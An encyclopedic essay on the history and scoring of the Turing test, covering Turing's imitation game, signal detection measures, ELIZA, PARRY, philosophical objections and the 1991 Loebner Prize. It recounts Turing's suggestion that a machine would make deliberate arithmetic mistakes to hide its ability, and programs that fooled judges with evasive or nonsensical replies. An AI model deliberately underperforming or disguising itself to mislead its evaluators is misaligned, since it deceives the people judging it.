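# Why tests based on telling humans from machines keep failing as measures of AI capability

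## Turing's imitation game and how such tests are scored

In a Turing test, a judge communicating only by text tries to tell a machine from a human being. The British mathematician Alan Turing described the first such test in 1950 and called it the imitation game. Researchers and contest organisers have since run many versions. Since the late 1990s, websites have also run the test in reverse, using a program that sets a puzzle and decides from the response whether the visitor is a person. People have often treated the results of both kinds of test as measures of what machines can do, although a machine's success in passing for human also depends on who is judging, for how long and under what rules.

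Turing's word for the judge was "interrogator". The hidden parties whom the judge questions, human or machine, are the witnesses.

### The game of 1950

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for three people and no machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room, and an interrogator (C) of either sex sits in another. C knows the two only as X and Y and must determine which is the man and which is the woman by asking them questions. A tries to make C answer wrongly. If C asks about hair, A might reply that his is shingled, with strands about nine inches long. B tries to help C, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Insisting that she is the woman does little good, since A can say the same. The answers are sent by teleprinter so that C cannot hear the players' voices.

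Turing then put a machine in A's place and replaced the question "Can machines think?" with whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as when a man and a woman played. The man-woman game therefore sets the score the machine has to reach, as the philosopher Jack Copeland stresses in an introduction to the paper (2004). If men mislead the interrogator in only 10% of games, a machine that does so in 10% has done as well as a man. Experimenters have seldom made this comparison. Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, complained that no study claiming that a language model had passed followed Turing's instructions precisely, and ran a man-imitates-woman game beside the machine's game as a benchmark.

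Turing's paper is not consistent about who plays A and B. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four pairings in it: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, and machine and man. Some commentators have concluded that the machine must impersonate a woman. Copeland thinks this is unlikely, because Turing later gives B's part to a man and in 1952 spoke of a machine pretending to be a man. Most later tests set a machine against a person of either sex.

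Turing replaced the question of whether machines think because answering it from the common use of the words "machine" and "think" would, he argued, reduce the matter to an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. The game gave him a question in clearer terms. It also separated intellectual from physical capacities, so that a machine would not be marked down for lacking skin or a voice. The questions could be on any subject, and Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines), a sum and a chess problem. In a 1952 BBC discussion, which the philosopher Diane Proudfoot describes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said that the judge could ask "anything". Much of the case for the game as a test of intelligence rests on this freedom, because a machine that cannot predict the next subject has to be ready for any of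 them.

In Turing's sample dialogue, the interrogator asks the witness to add 34957 to 70764. The witness pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, but the correct total is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but later in the paper he remarks that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would expose it. So even in the original game, a machine had to hide some of its ability in order to play well.

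Turing acknowledged that a machine might fail his test because its thinking differs greatly from a person's, just as a man pretending to be a machine would fail at once through slow and inaccurate arithmetic. He called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that it need not worry anyone if some machine does play the game well. The reply is fair, but it means that only a pass is informative. As Copeland puts it, success is arguably a sufficient condition for thinking but not a necessary one, so a machine that fails may be unintelligent or may just think differently from people.

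### The forecast for the year 2000

Later in the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The criterion he had already given was how the machine's record compared with the man's in the same role. Many readers have taken the 70% forecast for a rule of the game, but Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, state explicitly that it is not part of the criterion.

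Contest promoters nonetheless took up Turing's forecast. Gonçalves suggests they did so because it is the most fully specified version of the game in Turing's paper. It gives a type of judge, a time limit and a number. Even Shieber, a critic of the contests, confused the forecast with the test. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), he presented it as a prediction that computers would by 2000 "pass the Turing test at a reasonably sophisticated level". That reading leads easily to the rule that a machine passes if it deceives 30% of its judges.

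The promoters had some support in the text, since Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from "waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment described". Gonçalves reads this as rhetoric inside a thought experiment, and the 30% of wrong identifications as a picture of a future culture in which people speak of thinking machines without expecting contradiction. Turing may have meant it more literally than that. But even a literal trial would show only how good his forecast for the year 2000 was. In the 1952 discussion he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Unless he had grown much more pessimistic in fifteen months, he must have considered the five-minute result well short of success in the full game.

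### One witness or two

Turing's game is a three-party test: the judge talks to both a human and a machine, then says which is the human. Many experimenters have preferred a two-party test, in which the judge talks to a single witness and says whether it is human. Turing supplied precedents for this too. The 1950 paper likens the game without player B, the human witness, to an oral examination that tests whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In the 1952 discussion, published as Turing and Braithwaite's *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a jury replaces the single judge. Each jury judges many times, sometimes questioning a real man, and the machine must fool a considerable proportion of the jurors.

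Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, give two reasons to expect the three-party version to be harder for the machine. First, the judge has a real person for comparison, while a two-party judge has only a mental picture of how people behave. Second, the judge knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine. A two-party judge may have no idea how common machines are among the witnesses, and can go wrong by suspecting everybody or nobody.

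In a three-party test, the usual score is the machine's win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. A judge who guesses at random produces a win rate of 50%, so a machine at 50% is as convincing as the people it plays against. On this scale 30% is low. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, reached 23% in Jones and Bergen's experiments. In a two-party test, the machine's score should be compared with how often the same judges call real people human, and 50% has no special meaning. If they call real people human two-thirds of the time, a machine that they call human half the time has not matched people.

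The reliability of a verdict also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of texts written by machines. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, considers a detector that flags 95% of machine-written essays and 5% of human ones. Suppose that machines wrote 100 essays out of 10,000. The detector flags 95 of those and 495 of the 9,900 human essays, so only about 16% of the essays it flags are machine-written. If machines wrote half the essays, 95% of those flagged by the same detector would be machine-written.

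A CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart"), which websites use to screen visitors, is in essence a two-party test with a program as judge. The program sets a task that most people should be able to do and current programs should not, then marks the answer. *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses the common name "reverse Turing test" for such arrangements. The site rarely knows what share of its visitors are programs, and it must accept a tradeoff in which a stricter test turns away more people and a laxer one admits more programs. A fixed puzzle also lacks an advantage that Schnell sees in Turing's interrogator, who can choose each question based on the last answer.

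### Sensitivity and bias

A judge may let many machines pass either because they call nearly everyone human or because they cannot tell the difference. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied in studies of perception, separates these two causes. In *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) describe an observer who compares a quantity that varies from trial to trial with a threshold the observer sets. In a Turing test, the quantity is how human a witness seems, and the judge answers "human" whenever it exceeds the threshold. Humans score higher on average than machines, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is how far apart the groups are, and bias is where the judge sets the threshold.

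The standard measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations:

d′ = z(rate of calling humans human) − z(rate of calling machines human)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so a rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell humans from machines. A second measure, c, gives the distance of the judge's threshold from the neutral point, and is negative when the judge leans towards "human".

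Suppose a trusting judge, A, and a wary judge, B, question the same people and the same machine, one witness at a time.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls humans human | 90% | 60% |
| Calls machines human | 60% | 25% |
| d′ | 1.282 − 0.253 = 1.03 | 0.253 − (−0.674) = 0.93 |
| c (bias) | −0.77 | +0.21 |
| Correct verdicts, if half the witnesses are machines | 65% | 67.5% |

The two judges discriminate almost equally well, with A if anything slightly better, yet the machine "fools" A more than twice as often as it does B. If a machine passes by deceiving 30% of its judges, this one would pass easily with a panel of judges like A and fail with a panel like B. Raw accuracy is also misleading, though less so, because it ranks B above A. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the proportion of correct answers in a yes-or-no task reflects both sensitivity and bias, as does the hit rate or false-alarm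 rate alone.

A three-party test removes most of this distortion, because the judge can no longer call both witnesses human. If the judge picks whichever witness seems more human, the theory predicts a correct choice with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. The √2 enters because the judge is comparing two variable impressions. That gives 77% for A and 74% for B, so the machine would win about 23% of the time against the trusting judge and 26% against the wary one. The gap is now much smaller, and the machine does slightly better against the wary judge.

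Calculating d′ this way assumes that judges' impressions of humans and of machines are both normally distributed, with equal variance. If either assumption fails, d′ changes with the judge's bias, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal variance particularly doubtful. A difference as small as the one between 1.03 and 0.93 should be ignored in practice.

### Why a machine passes

d′ corrects for the judge's bias, but it does not show why a machine passed. A value near zero can result from a better machine, a weak judge or easy conditions, and tests since the 1960s include cases of each, often in combination.

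A better machine produces conversation more like that of people, which limits how well any judge can tell the two apart. Schnell states this limit for texts from two equally common sources: the lowest possible error rate is half the overlap between the two distributions. If the overlap is 20%, even the best possible judge errs in 10% of cases. If the overlap is complete, the best judge does no better than a coin toss. A pass shows that the machine has matched people in whatever the judge could observe only if the overlap is complete.

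Judges in an imitation game can miss differences that are present in the text. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of short answers to questions about stories, one written by a person and one by a GPT model. When the task was to pick the human answer, the judges' d′, a measure of how well they distinguished the two (0 is chance), was 1.10 against GPT-4 and only 0.27 against GPT-5. But a simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation still separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, down from 98.3% for GPT-4. The judges' performance therefore fell much more than the somewhat greater similarity of GPT-5's answers to human ones required. Zhao and colleagues call the information in the text its encoding and the judge's use of it readout. A win rate alone doesn't show whether judges failed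 because the text contained too little information or because they didn't use it.

A short time limit, a narrow topic or a ban on awkward questions will handicap even an expert judge by preventing the exchanges that would expose the machine. The organisers of the first Loebner Prize contest, in 1991, restricted each conversation to a single topic and forbade the judges "trickery or guile", because they saw no chance that a program of the day could survive Turing's own rules. Such limits remove the open questioning that was supposed to make the game a broad test of intelligence. Time alone may matter a lot. When Temtsin let participants question GPT-4 for as long as they liked, they took more than five minutes on average to decide, and only one mistook the model for the human.

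## ELIZA, PARRY and the first objections, 1966–1990

The first programs that people mistook for humans understood almost nothing of what people typed to them. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s, usually played a psychotherapist. PARRY, which the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues built at Stanford a few years later, played a paranoid patient. Much of both programs' success came from these roles. Meanwhile, philosophers were arguing about what passing Turing's game would show, and some also asked whether failing it would show anything.

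### How ELIZA produced a reply

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained the program in detail, partly to make it less impressive. He wrote that once such a program's workings are explained in plain language, "its magic crumbles away".

ELIZA had a dictionary of keywords. Each keyword came with decomposition patterns for splitting up a sentence, and each pattern with one or more reassembly rules for building a reply from the pieces. One of Weizenbaum's own examples is the sentence "It seems that you hate me":

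1. ELIZA scans the sentence from left to right, looks up each word in the dictionary and finds the keyword "you".
2. It tries the patterns that belong to "you". One of them is (0 YOU 0 ME), in which 0 stands for any number of words. The sentence fits, and ELIZA splits it into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
3. It applies a reassembly rule for that pattern, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), in which 3 stands for the third piece.
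4. It prints "What makes you think I hate you".

The rule drops the first piece and swaps the pronouns, so that the user's "you" becomes "I" and "me" becomes "you". It doesn't use the meaning of "hate". Weizenbaum compared the program to a foreigner with a good ear who has caught only the words "you" and "me" and wants to seem interested. The same pattern would fit "It seems you love and hate me" or a sentence with a made-up verb. If the user had stopped at "hate", the pattern would not have matched, because it requires a "me", and ELIZA would have tried another. The last pattern in the list was (0 YOU 0), which fits any sentence with "you" in it.

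A few more rules made ELIZA's conversation less mechanical. Some keywords outranked others, so ELIZA answered "My father is afraid of everybody" with a question about the father. It also worked on only one phrase at a time, using commas and full stops to decide what to discard. Given "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", it dropped "Well" and replied "Your boyfriend made you come here".

When ELIZA found no keyword, it printed a remark with no content or reused something the user had said earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user answers a question about her father with "Bullies". ELIZA responds with a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The program had stored an earlier sentence containing "my" and reused it because "Bullies" matched no keyword, but the response looks like a therapist's insight.

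Weizenbaum kept the keywords and rules in a script separate from the program, so that anyone could write a new one. Scripts existed in Welsh and German. The only serious ones in 1966 imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns a patient's statements back to the patient. Weizenbaum chose the part because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient will assume that the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes from the patient, as do the knowledge and insight that the patient then credits to the therapist.

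Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. His secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to read understanding into a program's output later became known as the ELIZA effect.

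Unlike Turing's judges, most of these users were not trying to find out what they were talking to, and the secretary knew it was a program. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), noted that ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do. That weakness makes it useful as a control in modern trials.

### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Colby had a more ambitious aim than Weizenbaum. He meant PARRY to be a theory of paranoia in the form of a program, so he needed a way to test it. Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971) proposed calling the simulation successful if psychiatrists could not distinguish its behaviour from a patient's in a diagnostic interview.

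PARRY classified whatever the interviewer typed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral, and kept running levels of fear, anger and mistrust. An insult raised anger, a threat raised fear, and either raised mistrust. Friendly or neutral remarks lowered all three. PARRY chose each reply from lists that Colby's team had written in advance, and the three levels and the topic determined which list it used. If anger was high while fear and mistrust were moderate, for example, it might answer "Do you know what you are doing?" If it recognised nothing in the input, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the topic or started a new one. A "strong" version simulated someone who had delusions about the Mafia and took offence quickly, while a "weak" version simulated someone who was only suspicious.

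Colby, Hilf and colleagues reported the first formal trial in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (1971). Eight psychiatrists each interviewed a hospitalised paranoid patient and PARRY by teletype, one after the other, without knowing that either might be a program. They rated each reply for paranoia on a scale from 0 to 9. The team then sent transcripts to 105 other psychiatrists, of whom 33 returned ratings. Across both groups, 15 judges rated the program as more paranoid than the patient, 20 rated the patient as more paranoid and 6 rated them equally. The team concluded that PARRY was a good simulation.

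The near-equality arises partly from combining two versions of PARRY whose differences from the patients nearly cancelled out. Judges who saw the strong version rated the program as more paranoid than the patient by 11 to 2, while those who saw the weak version rated the patient as more paranoid by 18 to 4. The team had intended the versions to differ this way, so the ratings support its claim to control how paranoid PARRY seemed. But judges could tell each version from the patients by its degree of paranoia.

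None of these judges had to say which interview was with a machine. Colby and Hilf put that question to new judges in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews...* (1972). They sent pairs of transcripts, one with a patient and one with PARRY, to 100 randomly chosen psychiatrists and, in case psychiatrists knew too little about computers, to 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery. *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (Colby and Hilf, 1973) describes a later trial with a version of PARRY that chose its replies at random, whatever the interviewer had said.

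| Judges | Program in the pair | Replies | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | PARRY | 41 of 100 | 21 (51%) |
| Computer scientists | PARRY | 67 of 100 | 32 (48%) |
| Psychiatrists | Random PARRY | 69 of 200 | 34 (49%) |

All three groups did about as well as they would have by guessing. The last row makes the first two much less impressive, since a program that completely ignored its interviewer did as well as PARRY. Colby himself concluded in a draft book chapter, *Validation* (1974), that when a poor model passes a test, "it strongly suggests the test is weak".

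The weakness lay largely in the questioning. Each judge compared one human with one machine, as in a three-party test, but could only read interviews conducted by someone else. Colby's team deliberately didn't tell the interviewing psychiatrists about the program, having found that informed judges start asking questions designed to catch a machine. The trials therefore left out those questions, on which Turing's game depends. Colby and Hilf accepted that PARRY would fail a stricter test, in which experts in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews themselves.

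The samples were also small. With 41 replies, the 95% confidence interval for the psychiatrists runs from 36% to 66.5% correct, and the upper end would mean a d′ of about 0.6, a modest ability to tell PARRY from the patients. *Validation* reports three patients, one of whom sat for six interviews, while the 1971 report counts four, one of whom took part four times. On either count, one person supplied at least half of the human transcripts. A member of the team also corrected the interviewers' spelling before their questions reached PARRY, which could not cope with typing errors.

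### Why a bad answer could look human

The comments psychiatrists recorded during the first trial show how PARRY's odd replies could pass as symptoms of paranoia. One psychiatrist asked the strong version whether it had been trying to avoid the underworld, and it replied that no one has any power over gangsters. He noticed that the answer did not follow from the question, but suggested that the patient might have become too defensive about the underworld to answer directly. When PARRY answered one of his questions with another question, he called this a kind of evasiveness common in paranoia.

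An irrelevant answer would normally be a good clue that the witness is a machine, but in an interview with a paranoid patient, a judge can take it as a symptom. Judges could also explain such answers by conditions other than paranoia. Three of the clinicians who tried early versions of PARRY diagnosed brain damage, because its misunderstandings made it seem inattentive. One judge found a real patient who answered fairly sensibly "somewhat like a put-on".

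In reply to the complaint that PARRY was a conjurer's trick, Colby (1974) conceded in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* that nobody had worked out what distinguishes human behaviour over a teletype, so that "almost anything is accepted as being human". He proposed having judges rate particular qualities instead of asking them which witness was the machine. Colby and Hilf sent transcripts to another 400 psychiatrists and divided 12 such qualities among those who agreed to take part. PARRY scored significantly higher than the patients on six of them, including anger, bizarreness and failure to understand language. The patients scored higher on delusions, averaging 3.06 against PARRY's 1.51.

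The transcripts contained differences between PARRY and the patients that psychiatrists could detect when they knew what to look for. The ratings also showed where the program needed work. On thought disorder, the patients averaged 2.99, a version of PARRY 3.78 and random PARRY 5.94. But on failure to understand language, PARRY was not significantly better than the random version. Colby and Hilf thought this kind of result was much more useful than passing the test, because a model builder who learns only that judges were guessing doesn't know what to improve.

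Weizenbaum thought the whole method absurd. In a 1974 letter to *Communications of the ACM*, he announced a simulation of infantile autism that needed no computer, only an ordinary electric typewriter that did not respond to anything an interviewer typed. The joke was crude about autism, but he was right that a device that computes nothing will match the original if the behaviour to be imitated is narrow enough. Data from Random PARRY had already supported nearly the same point. Later contest programs still used new characters with their own excuses for bad answers.

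### Can one performance establish an ability?

The philosopher Keith Gunderson had made a more general objection in *The Imitation Game* (1964), before either program was finished. In his version of the game, a person puts a foot through a hole in a wall and judges by feel whether a man or a woman has stepped on it. A box that drops rocks on the foot might do as well as the man. Nobody would conclude that the box shares the man's abilities, because many things can produce the same sensation in a toe.

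Gunderson drew two conclusions. First, a result does not show what process produced it. The steam drill outlasted the folk hero John Henry at digging railway tunnels, which proved that the work didn't require muscles, not that the drill had them. Second, thinking covers a great range of activities, and playing the imitation game is only one of them. A salesman who picks up some dust with a vacuum cleaner has not proved that it is "all-purpose", and a customer would want to see what else it can do.

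Both are objections to the claim that passing the test is sufficient for thinking. Gunderson does not deny that failing it may reveal a real deficiency in a machine.

Daniel Dennett argues in *Can Machines Think?* (1985) that a machine cannot do well in conversation with a judge without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things, because the judge may raise any subject. To know who "they" are in "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence", a reader needs to know something about committees, marches and politics. A few questions of this kind can therefore sample a large body of knowledge.

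Dennett tried this on CYRUS, a Yale program that answered questions in the character of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. It could report that Vance's wife had met the wife of the Israeli prime minister at a state dinner. But it had no answer when Dennett asked whether Vance had ever met a female head of state, an ordinary question that its designers had not foreseen.

This is a good reply to Gunderson, provided the questioning is unrestricted. Dennett knew that people can rig a quick test. He imagined identifying a great city by whether a visitor can, on any day, hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. The test works well enough until some small town buys in those four attractions and nothing else. Dennett thought Turing's test was too demanding to rig in this way, but his argument does not support a test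 in which the judges may not probe. Colby's judges could read only answers to psychiatric questions, which PARRY had been designed to handle.

James Moor had offered a different defence in *An Analysis of the Turing Test* (1976). He treated passing the test as inductive evidence of thinking rather than as a definition of it. People infer that others think from how they behave, without inspecting their brains, and Moor saw no reason not to make the same inference about a machine. Such evidence can be strong, but the conclusion might be overturned by further tests or by the discovery that the machine had produced its answers by some simple trick.

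Moor's version also answers Gunderson's first point, since evidence only has to make other explanations less likely, not exclude them all. But it makes it harder to set a simple rule for passing, because the strength of the evidence depends on how well the test excluded those explanations, and a five-minute chat with a polite judge excludes few of them.

### Block's machine

Block argued that passing the test is not sufficient for intelligence, because even a machine that could withstand any questioning might have none. He first removed the judge from the test. ELIZA had shown how gullible people can be, and he thought it silly to make a machine's intelligence depend on that. He considered instead the claim that intelligence is the capacity to answer sensibly whatever anyone says.

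Suppose the test lasts an hour. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in that time, because there are finitely many words and typists have a top speed. A large team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which one party's remarks are sensible throughout. To keep the machine in character, they might give the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine then works as follows:

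1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is over.

Block's machine gives sensible replies, but only by looking them up. Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that whatever intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own skill. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produced it. He rules out only certain kinds of process, such as looking up everything in a list, and would accept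 Martians as intelligent even if their minds were quite different from ours.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine, and Block does the arithmetic himself. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ particles, so even a machine that stored one conversation on each particle could not cover conversations longer than five sentences.

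Stuart Shieber, the critic of the Loebner contests, later calculated more carefully the longest test that a memorising machine could physically pass. His *Calculating the critical Turing Test length* (2014) derived this limit from the size of the machine's store and the density of the information in it. A machine with a store as large as the universe could pass a test of at most about 37 seconds. The number of possible conversations multiplies with every sentence, so even an enormous increase in storage adds very little time. His *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) also allowed for the time signals take to cross the store during a search, which lowered the limit to a few seconds.

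Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. One conceivable counterexample, however large, refutes the claim that intelligence is simply the capacity to answer sensibly. He is right, but this doesn't refute the claim that sensible answers are evidence of intelligence. Turing never suggested that he was offering a definition, and Moor explicitly rejected one. A judge who has talked to a machine for an hour can be sure that it is not Block's. Shieber therefore treats passing the test as something like a statistical proof of intelligence, which is weaker than a logical proof but strong enough for most purposes.

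Block also noticed a gap in the size argument, which rules out a machine that stores every conversation but not one that stores the likely ones and improvises the rest. He observes that real people misread questions, lose interest and ramble, so a machine might match them with a small set of stored conversations and "a bag of tricks" like ELIZA's. No law of physics rules out such a machine. How well it does depends on how hard the judge tries, so Dennett's insistence on unrestricted questions becomes important again.

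McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, suggests that even the full table might be intelligent. Programmers could automatically convert a computer model of a human mind, if one is possible, into a table that gives the same answers, rather than think up the replies themselves. They often make this kind of change to speed up a program. If the original model thought, McDermott argues, it is hard to see why the converted one would not. The table would have to reproduce details such as pauses, because Aunt Bertha would need longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. His argument shows that Block's verdict rests on an assumption about where the replies came from, though it does not prove that the table thinks.

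### When an intelligent machine would fail

Block also mentioned the opposite problem, that a good judge might recognise a truly intelligent machine by its "machinish" style and reject it for that reason. Turing had granted that this could happen, but Robert French argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that it was practically certain. French therefore objected to treating a failure as informative, though he was willing to accept that a machine that passed would be intelligent.

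French illustrated the problem with an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. The island's philosophers cannot agree on a definition of flight, so they devise a test. A judge watches two radar screens, one tracking a seagull and the other a supposed flying machine, and the machine can fly if the judge cannot tell which is which. Aeroplanes, helicopters and bats fail. The test identifies only things that fly exactly as seagulls do, and French thought Turing's test would likewise identify only things that think exactly as people do.

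French's evidence came from unconscious associations. In psychological experiments, people recognise "butter" as a word more quickly if they have just seen "bread". People build up such associations over a lifetime, and nobody could list them all. A judge could exploit them by asking a sample of people some odd questions before the test, then comparing the witnesses' answers with theirs. French's questions include how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, and how well "Flugly" would suit a child's teddy bear or a glamorous film star. People have never seen these words, yet they tend to agree about them because the sounds remind them of words they know. French believed that such questions would expose a machine that had not lived a human life, however well it reasoned.

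Banning such questions would not help much, in his view, because they cannot be clearly separated from ordinary ones. Almost any question draws on associations of this sort. This is a problem for Dennett's defence, because the freedom to ask anything, which makes the test hard for a simple program to pass, also lets a judge expose an intelligent machine for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

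The weak point in French's argument is the premise that only a human life can supply the associations. Many of people's associations also leave traces in their writing, where a program might learn them. French himself later suggested, in *Dusting Off the Turing Test* (2012), that huge collections of recorded human experience, and better methods of analysing them, might one day let a machine answer the questions he had expected it to fail.

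## The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman, 1991–2019

In 1985 the New York businessman Hugh Loebner suggested to a friend, the psychologist Robert Epstein, that somebody should turn the Turing test into an annual contest. He later pledged $100,000 for the first program that judges could not tell from a person, and the organisers gave a smaller prize each year to the best entrant. The Loebner Prize ran from 1991 to 2019 without anyone winning the $100,000. Some programs still deceived judges, often by giving them a reason to overlook bad answers, as PARRY had with its paranoia.

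In *Why a Loebner Prize*, Loebner wrote that people had discussed Turing's test for decades but nobody had formally tried it. He overlooked Colby's trials. He expected a yearly contest to advance AI and to measure its progress. He also hoped for what he called "total unemployment", with machines one day doing all the work.

### The contest of 8 November 1991

Epstein's committee, whose members included Dennett and Weizenbaum, spent nearly two years on the rules. Epstein writes in the opening chapter of *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2009) that the committee decided against pairing each program with one human, because this would be fair only if all the humans were equally convincing and would not show which program was best. Instead, every judge would talk to every program and person, rank them from least to most human, and draw a line between the supposed programs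 and the supposed people. The program with the best median rank would win the annual prize. It would also pass the test if its median rank matched that of any human, even the least convincing.

Epstein writes that the committee "took great pains to protect the computers". It gave each terminal a single topic and told the judges to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". It recruited the ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with little or no knowledge of computing. Seibel (1992) reports in *Turing Test, Etc* that applicants chatted with ELIZA at their interviews, on a laptop with no wires attached, and that over half of them said it was a human.

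The contest took place at the Computer Museum in Boston before an audience of about 200. The organisers had recruited four human witnesses, whom they called confederates, but equipment failures meant that only two could take part, alongside six programs. Shieber, who was a referee, reports that the resulting delay cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven, although Epstein recalls the judges changing terminals about every 13 minutes.

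| Witness | Topic | Judges who answered "human" (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Lisette Gozo (person) | Women's clothing | 10 |
| Cynthia Clay (person) | Shakespeare's plays | 7 |
| Joseph Weintraub's program | Whimsical conversation | 5 |
| Peter and Kenneth Colby's program | Problems in relationships | 2 |
| Simulated seven-year-old | Second-grade school topics | 1 |
| Three other programs | Burgundy wines, dry martinis, small talk | 0 |

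The two people also took the first two places in the ranking. Weintraub came third with PC Therapist III and won $1,500. Half the judges took his program for a person, and one newspaper reported in a headline that a computer had fooled half of a human panel. But the judges called the real people human in 17 of 20 verdicts. That gives a d′ of about 1.0, so the panel as a whole could distinguish the program from people, though not very well. Across all six programs, the judges mistook a program for a person in eight of 60 verdicts.

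The audience watched the same conversations on large screens and did much better than the judges. Of the 77 people who handed in forms, only five took PC Therapist for a human, and ten gave no answer. Epstein suggests that they did better because they could talk to one another, which the judges could not. Those who claimed expertise in computing ranked the terminals much as the others did.

### What the judges responded to

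The judges quickly recognized most of the programs as machines. One judge, Rose-Ann San Martino, asked the simulated schoolgirl about maths and got the reply "Acts are the way we make changes." When she asked about learning to read, she got the same sentence. She told Seibel that the two biggest giveaways were repeated answers and answers that ignored the question.

PC Therapist often ignored the question too, but it had thousands of stored jokes and quotations, along with rules like ELIZA's for turning a judge's words around. When one judge complained about the weather and asked for a joke, the program replied with the old line that everybody talks about the weather but nobody does much about it. It then turned part of the judge's message into a clumsy question and added a long groan. When asked to define whimsical conversation, the program compared it to a series of knight's moves in chess.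 The judge liked the image and asked a thoughtful question about it. The program's reply included "Were you always so sick sick sick?"

*Mind vs. Machine* (Christian, 2011) quotes these exchanges from a transcript, along with one judge's explanation. The judge, a Harvard graduate student, thought the program was human because it was "weird and funny, in a normal sort of way". San Martino felt that it had a personality, and she felt "a sort of sadness" when she learned that it was not a person.

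The organisers also let each programmer choose whether messages appeared all at once or one character at a time. PC Therapist typed character by character, made typing errors and corrected them. Another program did the same, but typed its correction ten times faster than any human could. Epstein thinks PC Therapist may have won "for the wrong reasons", because it was the only program that imitated human typing well and because people make allowances for a jester.

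Epstein's chapter and Shieber both report that three judges took Clay, a human participant, for a machine, though Seibel counts two. Her replies arrived in bursts, as people expected of a computer, and she often quoted long passages of Shakespeare word for word. At least one judge decided that no human would know that much about Shakespeare. Yet some of her answers were far beyond the programs in the contest. She told one judge that all the "s" sounds in Lady Macbeth's speeches made the character seem sinister and snaky. When another asked why people called Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson", she answered "His brooding" and returned to Shakespeare.

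Clay's knowledge counted against her, much as Turing thought perfect arithmetic would give a machine away unless it made deliberate mistakes. Judges who thought of computers as accurate and encyclopaedic could mistake an expert for a program, and a program that talked nonsense for a person. Epstein and a student later checked whether simpler factors, such as word length, sentence length and readability scores, predicted the rankings, but none of these did.

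### Shieber's critique

Shieber argued that Weintraub had won because of his choice of topic, whimsical conversation. This is a way of talking rather than a subject, and PC Therapist did it by producing a series of non sequiturs. A program that was supposed to discuss martinis had plainly failed if it couldn't say what gin is made of, but irrelevant answers from PC Therapist fit its topic, and if an answer happened to be relevant, the judge could credit the program with wit. Shieber named this strategy "PARRY's finesse". He thought it was an elegant use of a loophole and that Weintraub deserved the prize.

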